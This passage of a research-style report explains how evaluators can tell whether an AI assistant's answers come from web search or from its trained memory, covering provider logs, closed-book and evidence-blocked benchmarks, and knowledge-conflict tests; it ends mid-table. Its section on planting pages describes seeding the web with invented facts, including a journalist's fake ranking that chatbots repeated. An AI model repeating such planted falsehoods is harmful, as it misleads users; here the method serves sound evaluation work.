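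Google discloses the least about the pages themselves. Its sample response to a question about who won Euro 2024 contains Gemini's query, a block of code for displaying search suggestions, and two cited pages. It omits the pages' text and any results that Gemini didn't cite. In Google's other response format, each source has an address on Google's domain instead of the publisher's, and its title is only the website's name. To learn which page a link leads to, an auditor would have to follow it while it still works.

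### What users of the apps can obtain

Consumer app users generally see less than developers do. The app shows the answer, links to some sources and often a notice that the assistant searched. It may not show the exact queries or the pages the assistant retrieved but didn't cite.

Users in the European Union can get more by requesting their data under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users requested their conversation histories and donated them to researchers. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which draws on the same collection, ChatGPT's export contains the messages, the time of each and the model used. The record of the model helps with a problem from the previous section, where a tester couldn't tell which model had produced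 an answer in the app.

Amani and colleagues extended this collection to Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and their exports also included search queries, results and cited addresses. These records also have gaps, since their totals imply that queries were available for only about 37% of the ChatGPT turns that involved a search, compared with 90% or more for the other three assistants. Exports only cover conversations that have already happened, so they suit studies of past conversations better than tests in which the evaluator varies one thing at a time.

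### What a log can prove

Suppose a tester asks Opus 4.6 who the US president is, with search on, and the log shows no search for that turn. If the log is complete, the name didn't come from a new search. It could still have come from the weights, the hidden context, another tool, or an earlier search in the same conversation, since those results stay in the context window. Asking each question in a new chat rules out an earlier search.

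A logged search shows that the model ran a query, and perhaps which pages came back, but not that the answer depended on those pages. In Kale's test of older facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 607 of the 783 questions, and on 218 of those 607 it also answered correctly when Kale turned search off. Claude didn't need the search results for those 218 questions, though it may still have taken the answers from them. The query may also contain the model's own guess, as in the earlier president example.

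A model can also read a search result and reject it. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a lead model without search hands questions to sub-agents, which are separate copies of the same model that can search. In one run, a sub-agent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The lead model recalled the year as 2022 and wrote in its reasoning, "Subagent is wrong." A log of that run would show a search and a correct result, even though the lead model relied on its own memory.

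Such systems also make it easier to miss a search. In Stojanovska and colleagues' design, the lead model received the sub-agents' final answers but no record of their searches. An auditor with only the lead model's log would see that it had delegated a question, but not whether a sub-agent had searched for the answer. When the lead model was free to choose, it answered 21% of the items from memory, so a single reply could mix recalled and retrieved facts. A sub-agent could also fail to open a page without reporting the failure, and the lead model would then repeat a request that was bound to fail.

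If OpenAI did omit uncited pages from its logs in 2025, an empty log from that time doesn't show that GPT-4o answered from its weights. An auditor also can't rule out a page's influence just because the log doesn't list it. Strauss and colleagues could compare the pages listed in the logs with the pages the models cited, but they couldn't count the pages the models read.

The missing page text causes a further problem. To find out whether search results supported the claims in an answer, Amani and colleagues had to download the pages again themselves. A page may have changed since the assistant read it, and the assistant may have seen only an extract. They found no support for at least 15 to 20% of claims in any page that the assistant had cited or retrieved. Those claims may have come from the weights, but some could have come from text that was on a page at the time and has since gone.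 (Whether the assistant really used the pages it cited is a separate question.)

### What an outside audit would need

Strauss and colleagues want AI companies to adopt a standard record of every retrieval step. It would give each document a relevance score and a stable identifier, typically a hash of the document's address. A hash is a short code computed from text, and different texts almost always produce different codes. With such records, an auditor could count the pages an assistant retrieved and check which of them it cited. But a hash of the address stays the same when the page's content changes, so an auditor couldn't use it to establish what the model read.

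For an outsider to trace an answer to a search, or to rule one out, the log would need at least these fields:

- The time of the answer, the exact model version and any routing decision.
- Every tool available for that turn and whether the search setting was off, optional or required. This covers sources such as a sports feed as well as the web.
- Every tool call, including failed calls, calls from code and calls by sub-agents. If there were none, the log should state this explicitly, because an empty field could also mean that the operator withheld the data.
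- The full text of each query.
- The address of every result and a separate list of the pages that the model opened.
- The text that entered the context window, after any filtering, and the date of the copy it came from. Where copyright or privacy prevents disclosure, a hash of that text would at least let an auditor check it against a saved copy of the page.
- Any results from earlier turns that were still in the context window.
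- The citations, each linked to the passage that the model received.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each return some of these fields, but none documents all of them. The operator also produces the log, so an auditor has to trust that the log is complete. Regulators could compare a sample of the logs with the operator's internal records, but other outsiders need a check that doesn't depend on the operator.

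### Planting a page

An evaluator can publish a web page containing an invented fact, such as the winner of a prize that doesn't exist, and then ask the assistant about it. The model can't have learned the fact in training, and the fact is too specific to guess, so if the assistant gives the invented name, it almost certainly got it from the page or a copy of the page. The evaluator should ask the same question before publishing the page, to check that the assistant doesn't already give that name. Each test should use a new invented fact, since a page that stays online may end up in later training data.

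In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, posted an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the claim, while Claude was not. Germain wanted to show how easily people can manipulate AI answers, but his experiment also tests where the answers came from. ChatGPT and Gemini must have retrieved the claim. Claude's result is harder to interpret, because it may not have searched, its search engine may not have indexed the page, or it may have read the page and rejected its claim.

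The evaluator can also check the website's server log, which records each request for the page. A request just after the question, from an address the AI company has publicly identified as its own, is good evidence that the assistant opened the page, though it doesn't show that the page affected the answer. A request at some other time may come from a crawler, a program that collects pages for a search engine or for training data.

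The absence of a request in the server log is weak evidence that an assistant didn't retrieve a page, because it can read a stored copy. A search engine answers queries from an index of pages it has already visited, and may send the assistant an extract without contacting the website again. OpenAI gives developers a setting that restricts search to stored and indexed content, so a model can retrieve and repeat a planted fact while the server log records no request. Anthropic warns that its fetch tool also keeps copies, which may be out of date. If the evaluator changes the invented name on the page and asks again, Claude may give the old name from a stored copy, even in a new chat.

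Indexes also differ between companies, and sometimes within one service. Amazon Web Services offers web search for OpenAI models and keeps a separate search index for each geographic region, so the same question could turn up the planted page in one region but not in another. In Amani and colleagues' data, Reddit and YouTube were among the sites that ChatGPT's search returned most often, but neither appeared among Claude's results. An evaluator who planted a fact in a Reddit post could therefore conclude that only ChatGPT had searched when both had.

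New pages on obscure websites may not appear in search results. DeepSeek's search returned only about five results per query in the donated conversations, and the results on every platform favoured certain popular sites. Evaluators can make a page easier to find by using a rare invented name in both the page and the question, so that few other pages match. They can also bypass the search index by giving the assistant the page's address, but this tests whether the assistant can open a page, not whether it would have searched for one.

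## Testing with retrieval removed, blocked or made necessary

If evaluators can't rely on the operator's log, they can vary what the assistant has access to and see how its answers change. In a closed-book test, the evaluator removes retrieval, so the model has to answer from its weights. In an open-book test, the model may search, or the evaluator gives it documents. In an evidence-blocked test, the search tool works as usual, but the evaluator removes the documents that support the right answer.

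Comparing these tests shows the effect of retrieval only if nothing else changes. The evaluator should keep the same model version, instructions, sampling settings, amount of reasoning, number of attempts and answer format. This is hard in a consumer app, where turning search on or off can also change the hidden context. An evaluator who uses the API can supply their own search tool and keep the instructions constant, but the result then applies to the model with that tool, not to the product.

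Blocking evidence also requires control over what the search engine can find. Outsiders don't have that control over ChatGPT or Gemini, so they can only run this test on the underlying models with their own collection of documents.

### Counting gains and losses

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions closed-book and then asks them again with search.

| | Right with search | Wrong with search | Total |
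|---|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong closed-book | 34 | 26 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The score rises from 40 to 70, but this net gain of 30 consists of 34 gains and 4 losses. More generally, let *A* be the share of questions that the model gets right closed-book and *B* the share it gets right with search. If *G* is the share that changes from wrong to right and *L* the share that changes from right to wrong, then

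*B* − *A* = *G* − *L*

If an evaluator publishes only *A* and *B*, readers can't work out *G* and *L*. Scores of 40 and 70 could mean 30 gains and no losses, or 60 gains and 30 losses. In the second case, searching would have spoiled three quarters of the answers the model could get right without it.

The 34 gains are good evidence that retrieval helped. The 36 answers that were right both times could have come from parametric knowledge or from search, so search could have supplied anywhere from 34 to all 70 of the right answers.

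Even these limits depend on treating a right closed-book answer as knowledge and a wrong one as ignorance. Some right answers are lucky guesses. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) describes a test in which six models answered questions about documents without seeing them. Guessing would get about 3% of the questions right, because of those that had yes-or-no answers or named two options. Models can also recognise facts that they can't recall, so some of the 34 gains may depend on the weights as well as the search.

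### Variation between runs

Answers vary from run to run, so the model may get a question right closed-book and wrong with search purely by chance. Suppose the model gets 16 of the 100 questions right half the time, with or without search. Each has a one-in-four chance of being right closed-book and wrong with search, and the same chance of the reverse, so the evaluator should expect about 4 losses and 4 gains from these questions. Chance could then explain all the losses in the example, and search would really have helped with about 30 questions.

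To put this generally, let *pᵢ* be the probability that the model gets question *i* right closed-book and *qᵢ* the probability that it does so with search. If the runs are independent, the expected counts are

gains = Σ *qᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)  and  losses = Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*)

Randomness inflates the counts of both gains and losses, but it doesn't bias the net change, because subtracting the losses from the gains leaves Σ(*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*). Even if search has no effect, so that every *qᵢ* equals *pᵢ*, the evaluator will still see gains and losses on questions whose answers are uncertain.

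The simplest check is to run the closed-book test twice. If 4 questions go from right to wrong between two identical runs, 4 losses with search could be ordinary variation between runs. Repeating each question several times in each condition gives estimates of its *pᵢ* and *qᵢ*. Four or five runs are enough to distinguish a question the model nearly always gets right from one it nearly always misses, but not a 40% success rate from a 60% one.

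More runs don't make up for having few questions. If the 100 questions are a random sample of those the evaluator cares about, the standard error of the net gain is √((*G* + *L* − (*G* − *L*)²)/100), or about 5.4 points here. The true gain could plausibly be from 19 to 41 points.

Evaluators also need to check how a study combines its repeated runs. Some studies report the average over four attempts, while others report "pass@4", which counts a question as right if any of the four attempts was right. A model with a 10% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt would score 10% by the average and about 34% by pass@4.

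### A document collection that evaluators control

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check but hard to find. A typical question gives several obscure clues, and an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) has to find the one thing that fits them all. Agents usually search the live web, where results change over time and an evaluator can't remove a page.

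*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and told it to find pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking these pages and looking for better ones, after which 830 questions remained. To find distracting documents, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and collected the Google results. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 gold documents (those that contain the final answer) and 76 hard negatives, which look relevant but don't support the answer.

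This collection let Chen and colleagues measure how much an open-book score depends on the search engine. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly with BM25, an older method that matches keywords, and 35.4% with a newer method that compares meanings. When given all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% correctly. An evaluator who reports that search added 30 points should name the search engine, because the same model might gain far more or less with another one.

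Researchers still use BrowseComp-Plus. *CORE* (November 2026) reports tests on all of its 830 questions and on a version adapted to ClimbMix, an independently built web collection of about 553 million documents. The larger collection is closer to real web search, but blocking evidence there would be harder because the same fact may appear on many unlabelled pages. Even in the smaller collection, an unlabelled document might occasionally reveal the answer.

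### Searching with the evidence removed

High scores on BrowseComp could mean that agents are good at finding information, or that they already know many of the answers and use search to confirm them. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) describes three experiments meant to distinguish these possibilities.

The researchers first ran six models closed-book on BrowseComp and three other difficult benchmarks. The pass@4 scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%. MiniMax M2.5 scored highest on BrowseComp, at 44.5%. That is high for a test of searching, although pass@4 allows four tries. If the model had the same chance on every question, 44.5% would mean that about 14% of single attempts were right. Some of the answers may also have leaked into training data.

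With tools, MiniMax M2.5 gained 28.5 points to reach 73.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 49.4 points, from 20.4% to 69.8%. The final scores suggest that the two models search about equally well, while the gains suggest that DeepSeek is much better. But the gains exaggerate the difference, because MiniMax had fewer questions left to improve on. As a share of the questions each model missed closed-book, the net gains were 51% for MiniMax and 62% for DeepSeek.

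In the second experiment, the researchers removed every evidence and gold document from BrowseComp-Plus and left the rest of the collection searchable. They also stopped the models from reaching the internet through their programming tool. The scores below are pass@4.

| Model | Closed-book (%) | Evidence blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
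| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with a search tool that couldn't find the evidence than with no search tool. An evaluator who used the blocked-search test to measure what MiniMax's weights hold would get 8.0%, although the model can produce at least 44.5% of the answers in four tries.

In the third experiment, the models ran ordinary searches of the full collection, and the researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page. In later rounds of searching, the share exceeded 60%. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

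The researchers call this pattern "intrinsic knowledge dependence". They say agents guess an answer from memory, search for confirmation, and struggle when they don't find it.

### Were the models dependent on memory or just distracted?

The query data fits this account but doesn't establish it. An idea that first appears in a model's reasoning may not have come from memory, because the model may have worked it out from the question or from several earlier pages. People also search for things they already suspect, and they can still learn something new by doing so.

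Misleading documents could also have caused the collapse. With the evidence gone, most of the text left for a BrowseComp-Plus question seemed relevant but wasn't. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) measured the effect of such text on a small Llama model. With about 8,000 tokens of context, the model's accuracy was 68.5% when all the distracting passages were easy to dismiss, 38.0% when 10% of them were hard to dismiss, and 26.0% when 80% were. The length of the context may matter too. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) replaced the irrelevant text with blank space and found that performance still fell as the context grew, though less for commercial models.

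Other results suggest that irrelevant text usually does less damage than this. In *NanoKnow* (2026), the small model nanochat answered 22.6% of one question set correctly closed-book, and its score fell by 3.2 points when the researchers added only irrelevant documents. On another set, its score fell by 1.5 points from 16.9%. It therefore lost about 14% and 9% of its correct answers, compared with 76% in the blocked test. But nanochat read a few passages once, whereas the agents could keep searching and collecting misleading pages.

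*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) also found that agents can rely on what they already know. It replaced the search engine with a program that wrote fake results. Even when every document was false, the agents still correctly answered many questions from HotpotQA, an older benchmark based on Wikipedia. Those facts are probably much better established in the models' weights than the obscure ones in BrowseComp.

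A third explanation is that the models followed their instructions. The closed-book prompt in the LiveBrowseComp study told them to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to cross-check information and "avoid unsupported speculation". A model that remembered the right answer but found nothing to support it might reasonably have withheld it, and the scoring doesn't distinguish a refusal from a mistake. The researchers demanded a final answer only when a model ran out of steps or context.

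When removing documents lowers accuracy, refusals can account for most of the drop, at least in some systems. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that scientists can run on their own computers. Its developers took 50 questions that each depended on a single scientific paper and removed those papers from the collection. Accuracy fell by 36 to 60 percentage points, depending on the model. Each model then declined to answer 80% to 89% of the questions it had answered correctly with the papers present, which is mostly the right behaviour for a research assistant.

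An evaluator could separate these explanations by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only what the search tool returns. If accuracy is already low with the cautious prompt and no search tool, the instructions are responsible. If accuracy falls when the tool returns nothing, the model is probably abandoning answers it can't confirm. If accuracy falls only when the tool returns hard negatives, the hard negatives are misleading the model. The LiveBrowseComp study doesn't include these comparisons, so it shows that a fruitless search can suppress answers the model is able to give, but not how much of this is dependence on memory.

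Blocking evidence is more informative when the evaluator also runs the test with the evidence available, keeping the prompt and search tool the same. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) made this comparison with agents that take actions based on records. Across 43 cases, hiding one decisive record made three agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted in about half of the cases without it.

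### Questions about the last 90 days

The LiveBrowseComp researchers also built a benchmark of questions that models would have to search to answer. They collected recent entries from six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They discarded anything whose answer might soon change, as well as famous events, which they believe models can learn about within days through additional training.

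Annotators turned the remaining entries into puzzles like those in BrowseComp, each requiring at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. The answer to one is *Where do I go from Here?*, the title of an eight-minute art film released in March 2026. The clues include the film's two production companies, one of which shares its name with a budgeting method from the 1970s. Other annotators then looked for the recent clues in older pages, and the team dropped a question if all of its recent clues could be found there. It also dropped any question that at least one of three people could solve within 30 minutes. This left 335 questions.

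All eleven models in the study scored below 2% closed-book. With search, their average scores ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4. Their scores on BrowseComp were higher, from 51.4% to 77.3%. The researchers describe the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the scores in their results table give drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, with nine of the eleven models between 27 and 36.

The low closed-book scores are strong evidence that these questions require retrieval. It's less clear that the drop in search-enabled scores measures how much the models had relied on memory in BrowseComp. In a test of whether the new questions were simply harder, people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. But questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for agents, which may be worse at finding obscure pages that are only a few weeks old.

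If memory explained the drop, the models that answered the most questions correctly closed-book should have fallen the furthest. MiniMax M2.5 answered about twice as many BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly closed-book as GLM 5.1, yet its score fell by 32.4 points and GLM 5.1's by 34.1. The researchers also point out that the models' ranking changed. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart was 0.87 (1 would mean identical rankings), but only 0.74 between BrowseComp and the new benchmark. With only eleven models, that difference could easily be due to chance.

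A benchmark of this kind also goes out of date. The 335 questions concern facts from early 2026, which models trained later may have learned. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by having AI agents write the questions, so that the whole set can be replaced easily. The answers to its 800 questions are based on information that appeared after 1 January 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 got 46.2% right with tools and 9.0% without. Automation makes the questions less accurate, since only 87.8% of those in a sample passed all the human checks.

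The 9.0% is harder to interpret than a score near zero because some of the correct answers may be guesses. Others may come from the model's weights, since even the earlier Opus 4.7 has a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2026.

### What a cutoff date can prove

Evaluators often conclude that a model's information about an event came from outside its weights if the event happened after the knowledge cutoff. This inference is reliable only if the cutoff date is accurate. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.6 gives May 2025 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge, three months before the training-data date on Anthropic's help page.

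Suppose a tester turns search off and asks Opus 4.6 who won a small chess tournament in July 2025, and it gives the right name. If the May cutoff is correct, the answer looks like evidence of hidden context or a tool that is still switched on. If the August cutoff is correct, the model may have learned the name in training. The tester can't tell which explanation is right using events between those dates, and should ask about later ones.

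Even August may not be late enough, because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and could have included newer facts in the last stages of training. An event after the release is safer, if Anthropic hasn't updated the model since. The event should also be one that nobody could have predicted or announced in advance, since a model can name the host of next year's World Cup without having seen any news from next year.

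The cutoff is much weaker evidence about older facts, because a model may never have learned an obscure fact from 2019. Training data also tends to contain little about the last few months before the cutoff, since people go on writing about events for years.

A closed-book run is a better check than the date of the test material, and evaluators should do one for each model they test. Rousseau and colleagues assumed that no model could answer BrowseComp-Plus questions without documents, because the collection was too recent for current models to know. The six models in the LiveBrowseComp study answered between 19.7% and 44.5% of those questions closed-book, with four attempts. The assumption may still hold for Rousseau and colleagues' agents, most of which were much smaller.

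*Think Big, Search Small* (2026) used a test without retrieval to choose the model that would write its final answers. The paper compared ways of searching, with one fixed model answering from whatever the search found. Without retrieval, DeepSeek got 36.7% of the 3,869 questions exactly right and Qwen3-32B got 18.6%. The researchers chose Qwen3-32B so that better scores would be more likely to reflect better searching. Memory could still account for some of its right answers in the main study, since its score without retrieval was well above zero.

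### Scoring memory and search separately

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, launched the FACTS suite in December 2025, which gives models separate scores for memory and search (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its other two parts test answers about images and answers based on a supplied document.

FACTS Parametric, the memory part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), has 2,104 questions that models answer without tools. The researchers chose questions that reflect what users want to know and whose answers appear in Wikipedia, which every major model has probably seen in training. One example is the boiling point of triphosgene, a chemical. To keep the test difficult, they removed questions that any of five open models could answer.

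The search part has 1,884 questions, many of which require several steps. One requires finding the month in 2017 when the European Medicines Agency gave a special designation to a drug identified only by a database number. All models use the same search engine, Brave. Cheng and colleagues used obscure subjects and multi-step questions, and removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. They did not rely on events after a training cutoff, because models have different cutoffs and training data.

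The December 2025 results for six of the fifteen models were as follows. The margins of error are about two points or less.

| Model | Parametric (%) | Search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro recalled about twice as many facts as Claude Opus 4.5 but did worse with search. A single factuality score would hide this difference, and a developer who planned to attach a search tool could choose the wrong model. The newest overall figure is such a score, averaged across the four parts. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at the top of the leaderboard in March with 67.7%, slightly below the 68.8% that Gemini 3 Pro had scored in December.

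The memory score also depends on how often a model declines to answer. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the Parametric questions and was right on about half of those it attempted. The older o4-mini scored higher overall, at 20.4%, but it declined only 10.5% of the questions and was right on 22.9% of its attempts. Its higher overall score may therefore reflect more guessing rather than more knowledge.

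Claude Opus 4.5's search score is 42.6 points higher than its Parametric score, but the two parts have different questions, so the gap reflects the difficulty of each set as well as the effect of search. The search score may also include some memory, because removing questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash knew doesn't remove the others that a larger model knows. Gemini 3 Pro's high Parametric score suggests that it knows a good deal more than Flash.

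Google has released 890 of the search questions, so evaluators can fix this themselves. They could run a model on each question several times with the search tool and several times without it, under the same instructions, and count the gains and losses question by question.

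## Giving the model a document that contradicts what it knows

An evaluator can also change what the documents contain instead of removing them. Suppose a model with no documents correctly answers that the Sydney Opera House opened in 1973. The evaluator then gives it a document with the year changed to 1971 and asks again. If the model answers 1971, which it never did without the document, the year almost certainly came from the document. If it still answers 1973, the year came from somewhere else, most likely the weights. An accurate document would not let the evaluator tell the two sources apart, because both would give 1973.

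This is a knowledge conflict, a case in which the supplied text and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers. To run the test, the evaluator:

1. records the model's closed-book answer, ideally over several runs
2. supplies a document that supports a different answer
3. sorts the replies into the original answer, the document's answer and anything else.

### Swapping names in a passage

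In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created conflicts by entity substitution, replacing the answer in a passage with another name, usually of the same type. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. When the researchers changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked a model whom the US fought in the First World War, it still answered Germany.

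They summarised the results as a memorization ratio. If *pₒ* is the share of replies that give the original answer and *pₛ* the share that give the substituted one, then

*M* = *pₒ* / (*pₒ* + *pₛ*)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives the original answer 20 times, the substituted answer 50 times and something else 30 times. Its ratio is 20/70, or about 29%. A model that gave 2 original answers, 5 substituted answers and 93 others would have the same ratio, even though the document mostly led it to give neither answer. Evaluators should therefore report all three counts. "Other" answers were common in this study, and when the researchers examined 40 of them, nearly half were made up and appeared nowhere in the passage.

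The study used T5, a family of language models older than ChatGPT, which the researchers trained further on question-answering data. The ratio was about 30% on questions from that training data but 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not appear in it. On the training questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest. Both results are consistent with the original answers coming from the models' weights.

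However, the researchers did not record closed-book answers. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly when given the unaltered passage, so some of those answers may have come from the passage rather than the model's memory. That may partly explain the 1.5%, since a model can't fall back on a fact it never learned.

### Making the document more convincing

Swapping a name in a passage often leaves clues to the original answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage that names London as the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. Given this passage, ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. A model may reject such a passage because the text makes little sense, rather than because the model generally relies on its memory over supplied documents.

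Xie and colleagues tested eight models from 2023, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They asked each model for a closed-book answer and a paragraph of supporting background, then had ChatGPT write a fluent paragraph supporting a different answer. A separate program checked that each paragraph supported its answer. The researchers also showed each model its own paragraph and dropped the question if the model then changed its answer, since this suggested that it had no firm belief. On PopQA, a set of questions about named people, places and works, the models changed their answers in 2% to 17% of cases, depending on the model.

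The models tended to keep their original answers when the researchers only swapped names, but usually switched when given fluent paragraphs supporting a new answer. The memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4 when the models saw two fluent paragraphs for the new answer and none for the old one. Because the comparison used the same models throughout, it is good evidence that document quality matters.

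With one paragraph supporting each answer, the ratios rose to 43.0% and 65.4%. Xie and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that matches the model's memory. But a model that gives its original answer in this setting may have taken that answer from the paragraph supporting it. Paragraph order also affected the ratio for some models. For a small Llama 2 model, it was 33.3% when the paragraph supporting the model's memory came first and 82.8% when it came second.

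Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, object that earlier studies mainly used false documents to contradict true knowledge. In practice, people often add retrieval to correct a model that is wrong or out of date. The researchers therefore collected closed-book answers to questions from six datasets and discarded the correct ones. They also discarded wrong answers that the document did not contradict, such as those that were merely too broad. In one remaining case, a model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but according to the real passage, it was cholera.

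The three main models, all open and from 2023, kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. For two of them, an average of about 77% of answers became correct and about 21% changed to another wrong answer. An answer counted as kept only if it matched the old one exactly, so some of that 21% may have been the old answer reworded.

The models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared in the document. One question was who had headlined the Super Bowl halftime show. The passage named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model's wrong answer was Beyoncé. The researchers then added the model's wrong answer to other documents after the words "Unrelated text". On one dataset, Llama 2 kept 12.5% of its wrong answers with this addition, up from 1.4% without it. An evaluator who writes a conflicting document should therefore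 leave the model's original answer out of it.

### Measuring changes that don't flip the answer

Counting answers misses smaller effects. If a document lowers the probability of "1973" from 99% to 60%, the model's most probable answer is still 1973. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, propose two scores based on the probability of every possible answer. The persuasion score measures how much a document *c* shifts the answers to a question *q*:

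ψ(*c*, *q*) = Σₐ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) ln [*p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*)]

Here *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) is the probability of answer *a* when the model reads the document, and *p*(*a* | *q*) is its average probability over all the documents in the test. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score for the question, weighted by how often each document occurs:

χ(*q*) = Σ_c *p*(*c*) ψ(*c*, *q*)

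Suppose an evaluator uses two documents equally often, and the model gives only two possible answers.

| | Probability of "1973" | Probability of "1971" |
|---|---|---|
| With the document that gives 1973 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| With the document that gives 1971 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The persuasion score of the false document is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4), or about 0.18. The same calculation gives about 0.23 for the true document, so the question's susceptibility is about 0.2. If the model ignored both documents, all three scores would be zero.

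Both persuasion scores are positive even though the documents push the model in opposite directions. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a targeted score. In its simplest form, the score is the probability of a chosen answer with the document minus its probability without the document. If the model gives "1971" a probability of 0.2 with no document, the false document, which raises that to 0.7, scores +0.5, and the true one, which lowers it to 0.1, scores −0.1.

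Du and colleagues tested their scores on Pythia, a family of older open models, with questions on 122 topics. On 73 of the topics, documents shifted one mid-sized model's answers about real people and places significantly less than its answers about invented ones. Susceptibility also tended to be lower when a name and its answer had appeared together more often in the training data. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, but it suggests that facts that appear often in training are harder for a document to override.

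These scores require answer probabilities, which consumer apps don't show. Du and colleagues approximated them from the next token alone, which is unreliable when two answers begin with the same token, as 1971 and 1973 may. An evaluator can instead ask the question many times with and without the document and compare how often the model gives the document's answer. This estimates the targeted score, although with 20 runs per condition, each proportion can have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

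### Telling the model which source to use

Whether a model should follow the document depends on the task. A summary should match the document even if the document is wrong, while a fact-check should not. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts the same and varied the task.

They asked the model about each belief in several ways and kept only answers that stayed the same while the model rejected the alternative. They then gave the model a document that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. If a model believes that debris from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible alternative is that the pull of Mars's gravity formed them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

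The models had to do one of five things: copy a sentence from the document, answer from the document alone, answer from their own knowledge alone, give both answers, or answer from two passages that disagreed. Conflict had little effect on copying but lowered scores on the other tasks.

GPT-5.2 was the most recent model tested. When told to use only its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a document that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. When told to use only the document, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible document than with one that matched its beliefs. It therefore used the document when it should have used memory, and sometimes did the reverse.

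The datasets contain only questions with at least two acceptable answers, so some of what the test treated as knowledge was closer to opinion. GPT-5.2 might keep its answer more often when a document contradicts a settled fact.

Sun and colleagues also found that, when grading these tests, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less often than the humans agreed with each other. In one case, a model had faithfully repeated a document's false advice about toothache, including putting motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, although the task was to answer from the document. Questions with short, fixed answers avoid much of this problem.

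### Three predictions and a test

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies seemed to disagree because they had set up different situations. The paper predicts what will matter most in each:

- When the model sees a single document, the quality of the document matters most.
- When the model's own answer and a conflicting document are both in play, it matters most how well the model knows the fact.
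- When the task specifies which source to use, the instruction matters most.

The test used 450 PopQA questions, one-sentence false documents and no system prompt. In the first condition, the prompt contained both the question and the document. In the second, the conversation already contained the question and the model's closed-book answer, and the next message introduced the document as a new source that contradicted that answer. The third used 100 questions and instructed the model to answer from its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false document.

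| Model | Document alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
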